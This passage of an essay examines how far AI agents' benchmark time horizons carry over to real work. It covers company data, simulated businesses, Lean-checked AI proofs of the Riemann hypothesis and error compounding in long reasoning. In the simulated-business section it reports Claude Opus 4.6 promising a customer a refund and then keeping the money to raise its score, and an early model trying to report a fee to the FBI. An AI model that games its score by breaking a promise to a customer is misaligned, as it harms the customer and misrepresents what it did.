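The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit many forecasts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) combined OpenAI's data with similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He then estimated the horizons METR's method would give for each company's models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. At 80% success, the estimated benchmark horizon was 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times that inside Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast from 2025, gave ratios of 111 and 114.

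Naam also compared the companies' internal figures with the leading model of 1 September, whose 80% horizon he estimated at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. These ratios are less informative than 33 and 41, because staff at OpenAI and Google were not necessarily using the leading model.

His explanation is that test designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they choose clear-cut work over the messier work of a real job. He credits METR with understanding this problem and working on it, but he thinks forecasters should rely on real-world data, now that it exists, instead of extrapolating from tests.

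Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The rates in the table also suggest this, since they imply that the 80% horizon rose from 13 minutes in March to 17 minutes in October, while METR's trend would have nearly quadrupled it.

However, this calculation is fragile, since it uses tasks of two to eight hours to estimate success on tasks of about 15 minutes. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 38 minutes, more than double the estimate from the better results. Success rates for shorter tasks, which OpenAI also tracks, would be a better basis. The 50% horizon hardly depends on which tasks are used. It grew 2.6-fold over the seven months, compared with 3.8-fold on METR's trend, so the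 gap at 50% is widening, but slowly.

### Is the comparison like for like?

In one of the three objections Naam lists, some critics doubt that the ECI is the right measure. But the gap does not depend on the ECI. On METR's tasks, the strongest models reached about 40 hours at 50% success in November, which is 17 times the 2 hours 21 minutes inside OpenAI.

Others suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam says he used little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so. Anthropic has published one related measure. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so nobody can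 convert it into a time horizon. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that could not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with results inside those companies.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, but a researcher in a hurry may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there, or to analyse data it has no permission to read. If 15% of delegated tasks are like this, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on shorter tasks. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the measured 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 5.7, although the model was just as capable. The 50% horizon would shrink by only about a third. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80% at any length.

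The human times may not match either. METR times people who are new to a project, and its 2025 paper on time horizons reported that such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. OpenAI's September edition describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take. If that means OpenAI's own researchers, a job listed at 12 minutes might take one of METR's testers an hour or more. This gap could distort the comparison more than the differences among METR's testers, which ErnestScribbler found could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

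The ratio of two time horizons can also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a model with a 12-minute horizon is almost as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon. If the benchmark horizon is 6.6 hours, or 33 times 12 minutes, only the 13-fold increase from 30 minutes to 6.6 hours represents a substantial gain in ability.

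Multiplying a factor of 5 from the human times by 5.7 from impossible tasks would give 28, most of Naam's 33. Neither factor comes from OpenAI's internal data, so the real distortion could be much smaller. Researchers probably also choose tasks they expect agents to manage, which would make the internal rates look too good. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, as Newsroom America notes.

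Naam's figures can help a manager decide what to delegate, because an impossible request wastes time no matter who is at fault. They are also evidence against forecasts that equate a benchmark horizon with the length of job an agent can take over. But they are weak evidence that a model's reasoning breaks down as tasks get longer, because a large share of the failures may have nothing to do with length.

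### Tasks that need judgement

METR has started to test work that a program can't score. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers then assessed the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Yet it also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

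The two statements sound contradictory, and the article does not define METR's standard. Most plausibly, the best designs came close enough to that standard to make reviewers hesitate, but none was good enough for METR to want to use it. If so, the headline that no design was useful is true but leaves out a year of clear improvement.

Any test with a single pass mark can hide progress in this way. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* makes this point about research ideas and experimental designs, which people accept or reject as a whole. If each generation of models produces better ones that still aren't good enough to accept, users may feel nothing has changed.

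If the quality of designs follows a bell curve, and three successive generations of models average three, two and one standard deviations below the pass mark, then 0.1%, 2% and 16% of their designs will be acceptable. A reviewer who read 20 designs from each generation would expect to find none, then none or one, and then about three acceptable designs. The models would have improved by the same amount each time, but the reviewer would notice little until the third generation. A run of failures is therefore not evidence of a permanent limit.

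In another of METR's tasks, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tests of this kind are still rare. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, METR had ten working days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR ran a few tests of its own, including a benchmark of conceptual argumentation and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

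Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Human judges cost more than automatic checks and often disagree, so each data point is less informative. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Running a simulated business

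A simulated business is partway between a benchmark and a real project. The agent has to plan months ahead and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, but its final score is the amount of money it has.

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built one of the first such tests, described in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. No single step is difficult, but early models often lost track of the task. One treated a daily $2 fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

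In the harder second version, the agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, which takes thousands of messages. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier. Opus 4.6 could evidently keep a business going for a long time, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

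The trial also showed that a clear score can leave out things that matter. Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. In one run it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Keeping the money raised its score slightly, but a real shop owner would probably want the customer to get the refund.

Models did worse at KellyBench, General Reasoning's simulated season of football betting, where they lost money on average. Most people who bet on football also lose money, so this alone does not show that the models were worse than people. Feedback is also much less clear than in the vending business, where sales fall within days if a price is too high. A bettor with a good method can lose for weeks through bad luck.

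### Why do agents do worse on real work?

Missing context, vague goals, slow feedback and poor judgement about what is worth doing could each explain why success on tests does not carry over fully to real projects. The agent at the online shop might not know that the accountant closes the books every Friday. Its only instruction might be to "make the checkout better", and it might have to wait a month to find out whether customers are happier. It might also spend a week on a fault that affects three customers a year. Existing evidence only partly distinguishes between these explanations.

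An agent's lack of context seems to matter less when the information it needs is written down. In OpenAI's September edition, staff describe agents as excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams saw attendance fall in 2026 at their office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A model is unlikely to have learned much about this infrastructure from public text, so the agents presumably get what they need from code, documents and error messages. They also find out quickly whether a repair has worked. Knowledge that people have never written down may be a much greater obstacle.

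Scoring a philosophical argument requires neither inside knowledge of a company nor a long series of actions, so the models' weakness there suggests that poor judgement is a separate problem. A result from December 2025 is consistent with this. GPT-5.2 solved 77% of a set of olympiad-style science problems but only 25% of open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. The model worked from written questions in both cases, with no more access to colleagues' knowledge in one than in the other. However, the research tasks may have been harder, and GPT-5.2 is now several generations old.

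The simulated businesses largely rule out vague goals as the only explanation, because the agent has a clear measure of success, its bank balance. Opus 4.6 also had frequent feedback from its sales. Poor strategy is therefore the more likely reason its profit was low compared with Andon Labs' estimate, although that estimate is uncertain.

OpenAI's count of human interventions does not distinguish between the causes of failure, because a researcher may interrupt an agent to supply a missing fact, clarify the request or stop unproductive work. A better experiment would rerun tasks that agents had failed, making one change at a time. One group of agents would get background notes from an insider, another a precise description of the goal, and a third a quick way to test its work. If only the notes helped, the problem would be missing context. Tasks that agents still failed with all three would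 point to weak judgement or a lack of basic ability.

OpenAI interviewed some of the researchers who use these agents most, and The Rundown AI reports that they also criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop" they produced. The researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas. Until August, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote at OpenAI, so researchers had given them few chances to show whether they could do it.

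Slow feedback may be one reason for poor judgement. Reinforcement learning works best with quick, reliable checks, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then it can be unclear whether the idea or the execution was at fault. A model therefore gets far less practice at choosing projects than at completing them.

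## What do AI proofs of famous mathematical problems show about long reasoning?

Mathematics offers the quick, reliable feedback that choosing a research project lacks. The goal is exact, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, is zero only at some well-understood "trivial" points and on one line in the complex plane. This implies that the number of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

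### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's note about the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he identified the area of number theory where something similar might work for the real problem. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of the work.

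The proof builds on Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The method depends on repeated roots, such as the double root of (x − 1)²(x + 1) at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated roots. Claude proposed imitating them with a chain of theta lifts, a known operation that carries objects in number theory from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, it suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

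Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, but the collaboration began earlier. Anthropic had previously described how Claude, when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, failed but found a new result about the zeta function, which Alpöge helped to examine. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of the later work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic has apparently not published how much computation the later work took.

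Alpöge's account of how much Claude contributed deserves some caution because his employer had gone public the day before, though he rejects the cynical interpretation of the timing. Anyone can check the proof itself without relying on his word, because he released it in Lean.

### What a proof checker does

Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into the language Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of results that Lean has already checked. Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and earlier results.

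Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why checking proofs in Lean helps, using the lemma that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that neither factor is negative. A tired reader might miss the error because the conclusion is true, but Lean rejects the first step because the product multiplies out to x³ + x² − x − 1. Lean accepts the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the proof then follows because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1. Once Lean has accepted the lemma, later proofs can use it without repeating the argument.

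In a long informal proof, one false lemma can invalidate everything that depends on it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the Riemann proof. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a proof that long would more likely than not contain an error. With Lean, an agent can find a faulty step as soon as it writes it.

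Lean also reduces how much an agent has to remember. To use a lemma, the agent needs its statement but not its proof, so a job too long for any context window can become many shorter ones. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) describes a placeholder called "sorry", which Lean provisionally accepts in place of any proof. An author can state the main lemmas, check that the theorem follows from them, and prove them later, much as ABSTRIPS planned in outline first. Anyone relying on the theorem must first confirm that no placeholders remain.

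The kernel does not check whether a correct lemma is useful. Robinson's resolution method also produced only valid statements, and most of them did not help complete a proof. Someone still has to decide which lemmas to prove, and Claude contributed to that planning with its chain of theta lifts.

### Checking 17 million lines

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard sets four tests for an AI-generated Lean proof. The theorem as written in Lean must mean what mathematicians mean by it, the code must compile, the proof must establish exactly that theorem, and it must not rely on a bug in Lean.

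Even a short formal statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake could make a famous problem trivial, and Lean would still accept a proof of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that people had already added to Mathlib.

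*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Alpöge's code passed all four tests within about a day. Dozens of people compiled it, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Volunteers also ran several independently written checkers in case Lean's kernel had a bug. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files and using a second kernel to recheck the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the final theorems depend on. Neither check found an error.

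The argument can be much shorter than 17 million lines. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day, including one that used six kernels. The number of lines or lemmas also does not measure the longest chain of dependent steps, since many lemmas may be independent of one another.

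### Navier–Stokes and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down by developing infinite speeds in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved it (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The proof shows that a flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the result among theorems with formal proofs. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a flow can also break down without an outside force.

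About 10,000 agents reportedly produced OpenAI's proof over 88 hours, which would be about 100 years of machine time if all of them had worked throughout. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) puts the computing cost at millions of dollars.

The Lean proof does not show that OpenAI's written paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ in places. For example, the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers do not say that the paper is wrong. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty proof of the polynomial lemma into Lean, but the model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof.

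The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that the real parts of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. It is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that these real parts all equal ½. OpenAI published a proof of the weaker form on 6 October, among 722 manuscripts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts have worked through the proof, including Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques it partly uses. They found unexpected connections between old concepts, but no new concepts. Evidently, a model can produce an important argument that specialists can follow and explain.

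The October results also needed less human direction than the Riemann proof. Torres notes that most came from a single prompt. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. That average may not apply to the quasi-Riemann proof. It would also be less impressive if it left out many failed attempts on other problems.

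### One sign error, three withdrawn manuscripts

Less than a day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. OpenAI had warned that some results without a formal proof "could have issues", as *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes.

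Roughly 400 of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code, so the withdrawals affected fewer than 1% of the unchecked ones. But these are only the errors found within a day, and the true error rate could be much higher. An unchecked mistake can also spread, as it did when the model wrote two more papers that depended on the step with the wrong sign. Lean would have rejected that step, and the model could have tried to repair it before writing them.

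Some of the manuscripts that came with Lean code have gaps too. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

People also make mistakes in long informal proofs, and AI can help find them. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and considered far from ready. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Models can therefore catch some errors in a very long argument without Lean, at least when people judge whether the objections are sound.

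### How much of this is the model's own reasoning?

The Riemann proof shows that systems built on language models can sustain very long correct reasoning. Even the short version runs to tens of thousands of lines, and several independent programs have accepted it. But the system that produced the proof included Lean and an expert as well as Claude, so the proof does not show what a model could do alone.

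In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally", that is, with or without a checker. The quasi-Riemann proof supports this view. Still, people who work with AI proofs do not rely on unchecked ones. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. People have no realistic alternative to a checker for arguments as long as the original Riemann proof.

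Alpöge's part is harder to judge because he chose the setting in which the proof succeeded, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found it without him. The single-prompt results show that a model can sometimes solve an open problem with little guidance, but Claude might still have needed his help with this one.

Computation alone cannot explain the results, because a blind search would fail on any budget because of the combinatorial explosion. The model must have narrowed the choices very well, which Lighthill doubted general heuristics could do. Extra computation allows more attempts and more agents, and it may determine which problems a company can afford to solve. But the more a proof depends on millions of dollars' worth of attempts, the less it shows about how reliable any one attempt is.

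It is also unclear how far the ability carries over to other work. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. That is plausible, but with the Riemann proof, the work that could be tested went better than the work that could not. A computer can test a shortened version of the Lean code by counting the lines and checking that the theorems still hold, and the short version appeared within five days. Explaining the proof to mathematicians has no such test. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an unreadable travesty. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Alpöge says that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and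 Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it. This evidence is only suggestive, because a clear explanation may take longer than a few weeks.

A checker also needs an exact statement of the goal, which can be difficult to write even in mathematics. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The online shop's engineer would have the same difficulty. The engineer could specify that no order is charged twice, and an agent could prove that the checkout meets this specification. The proof would not have revealed the old line of code that made the accounts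 wrong, because nobody would have thought to mention the accounts in the specification.

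## Do small errors inevitably ruin a long chain of reasoning?

Lean rejects a false step in a proof as soon as an agent writes it. Most long tasks have no such checker, so a small mistake can go unnoticed and spoil everything that follows. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this problem is fatal for today's language models. One of his slides at a New York University debate was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time, as nearly all current language models do.

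Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. It then gets t steps right with probability pᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows if p is below 1. A model that is 99% accurate on each step completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, but it completes 1,000 steps without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Setting pᵗ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the step horizon at 50% success:

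t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 or 0.99 gives the horizon at a higher success rate.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. Accuracy has to rise only from 99% to 99.992% for the horizon to double seven times, from 69 steps to about 8,800. Progress on single steps can therefore seem to stall while the horizon keeps growing exponentially.

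LeCun's argument shows that a model with a fixed error rate will fail on a long enough task, but not how low later models can bring that rate. It also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects one. Both assumptions are wrong for current systems, though this doesn't always help them.

### Is the risk the same at every step?

If every token counts as a step, the argument proves too much. With a 1% error rate per token, a model would practically never produce a correct answer of 10,000 tokens, yet reasoning models often do. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) explains this by separating a few key tokens, which hold the argument together, from the many that are easy to predict. The chance of a correct answer is then roughly

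(1 − a)^m × (1 − b)^(n − m)

where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of key tokens, a is the error rate on key tokens and b is the much lower rate on the others. If an answer of 10,000 tokens has 50 key ones, with a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere, it is correct about 60% of the time.

This helps only if m grows much more slowly than n. That is plausible for an essay, where most words just complete a phrase. In a long calculation, the number of steps that matter grows in proportion to the length, so the original argument applies again.

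Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment is a good test of whether the risk of error stays constant, because the model repeats the same task at every turn. At a constant 99% accuracy, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test without reasoning, had less than an even chance of completing 15, despite a nearly perfect first turn, so its accuracy must have averaged about 95% or less. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model properly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake could not by itself make all later turns count as failures.

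They suspected that the models' earlier mistakes were causing later ones. To test this, they rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the record contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another. Larger models handled long records better than smaller models did, but they were no better at handling records with errors.

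When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, the effect disappeared, and their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Their context also left out their earlier chains of thought, and they seldom referred to their earlier answers, so they handled each turn almost independently.

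The researchers then measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error every 9,750 steps.

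Adding numbers is an unusually forgiving test because a model can add them in any order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with a chain of matrix multiplications. Reasoning again made a large difference. They also read other researchers' records of failed agent runs and found something like self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what caused each failure, and an agent may repeat an action for other reasons.

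Zhao (2026) found in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that reasoning models do not have a constant error rate either. In Zhao's task, the model starts with a number, multiplies it by a number from one list, adds a number from another, and repeats with the next pair. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times each with 24 steps, and eight times each with the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but only 573 of 800 at the long one.

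Most of this drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of the gap. A company that measures p on short tasks and uses pᵗ to predict success on long ones may therefore be too optimistic.

### The half-life model

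The compounding argument also works with time instead of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. If h is the half-life, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

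S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The half-life is then METR's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, where S(t) = 0.8, is h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third of h. The 99% horizon is h × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about one seventieth of h. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's tasks and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

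METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, rather than three times.

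In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale, and κ (kappa) sets how the risk changes during a task. The half-life model is the special case where κ is 1. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. κ was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6. For people, it was 0.37.

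This matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about three seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long these horizons are.

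An agent's risk of failure can also seem to fall during a task when it is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same half-life, it would succeed at 7% of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds at 29%, and nearly all of those are easy. The overall success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life would predict, even though the risk is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that METR's curves alone can't rule it out.

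Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls within a task. There were signs that it rises for the strongest models, but in METR's newer data these disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The calculation also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, which was false in Zhao's own experiments. It is therefore still unclear whether an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

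### What correction changes

Suppose a model makes errors at a rate of e per step and fixes a share c of them before they do any harm. The effective error rate is then e(1 − c). With an error rate of 1%, catching 90% of errors raises the 50% horizon, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%, from 69 to 693. Catching 99% raises it to 6,931. The effect is the same as using a model that makes fewer errors per step, so the chance of success still falls exponentially, but more slowly.

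The formula assumes that the check never spoils a correct step. If the checker also "fixes" a share f of the correct steps by making them wrong, the rate becomes

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If e is 1%, c is 90% and f is 0.5%, the horizon falls from 693 steps to about 116. Sinha and colleagues found a similar problem when they told models to recheck the running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

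Some kinds of error are also much easier to catch than others. Suppose the agent moving the online shop to a new payment service makes a coding slip in 0.9% of steps and misunderstands what the shop needs in another 0.1%. Even if tests catch every slip, the misunderstandings remain and limit the horizon to 693 steps. Running more tests of the same sort would not raise that limit.

Ord saw the exponential decline as indirect evidence that agents in early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were already much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which had tended to repeat failed actions.

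### A million steps without an error

With enough correction, even a weak model can complete an extremely long chain. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Their system correctly made all 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves of the shortest solution.

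The system, called MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. Each call includes the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Because each call omits earlier history, the context doesn't grow, and it contains no long record of mistakes for the model to repeat.

MAKER also takes a vote on every move. It keeps asking the model the same question until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong one wins. The winner has k extra votes in both, so the odds in favour of the right answer are pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ, and the vote is correct with probability

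1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. With k = 2, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and with k = 3, the value Meyerson and colleagues used, it succeeds 99.9% of the time. A billion moves would need only k = 4. The number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so total cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s). Voting answers LeCun's argument more fully than a check that catches a fixed share of errors, because modestly more voting can keep the chance of success high however long the task becomes.

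But voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. In two runs on the same 10,000 random moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times. Some moves in the full run were harder, though, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that long or badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The researchers discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked the model again instead of trying to repair it. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

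Sinha and colleagues had also tried voting on the running total, but it barely helped. They took all their samples from a model answering without reasoning, in the same conversation, with any earlier mistakes still in it. Those conditions may have made the samples more likely to share an error.

MAKER solved the problem of execution, not planning. The researchers put a correct strategy in the prompt and decided in advance that one move would count as one step. They acknowledge that they could easily have written a short program to solve the puzzle. Voting suits single moves because each has one right answer, which the model nearly always finds. If each call had to produce many moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the computation needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

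The online shop's engineer had no such list of steps. A hundred copies of a model could all agree that the job is finished if none of them had seen the old line of code in the accounts.

### Two arguments for an intrinsic limit

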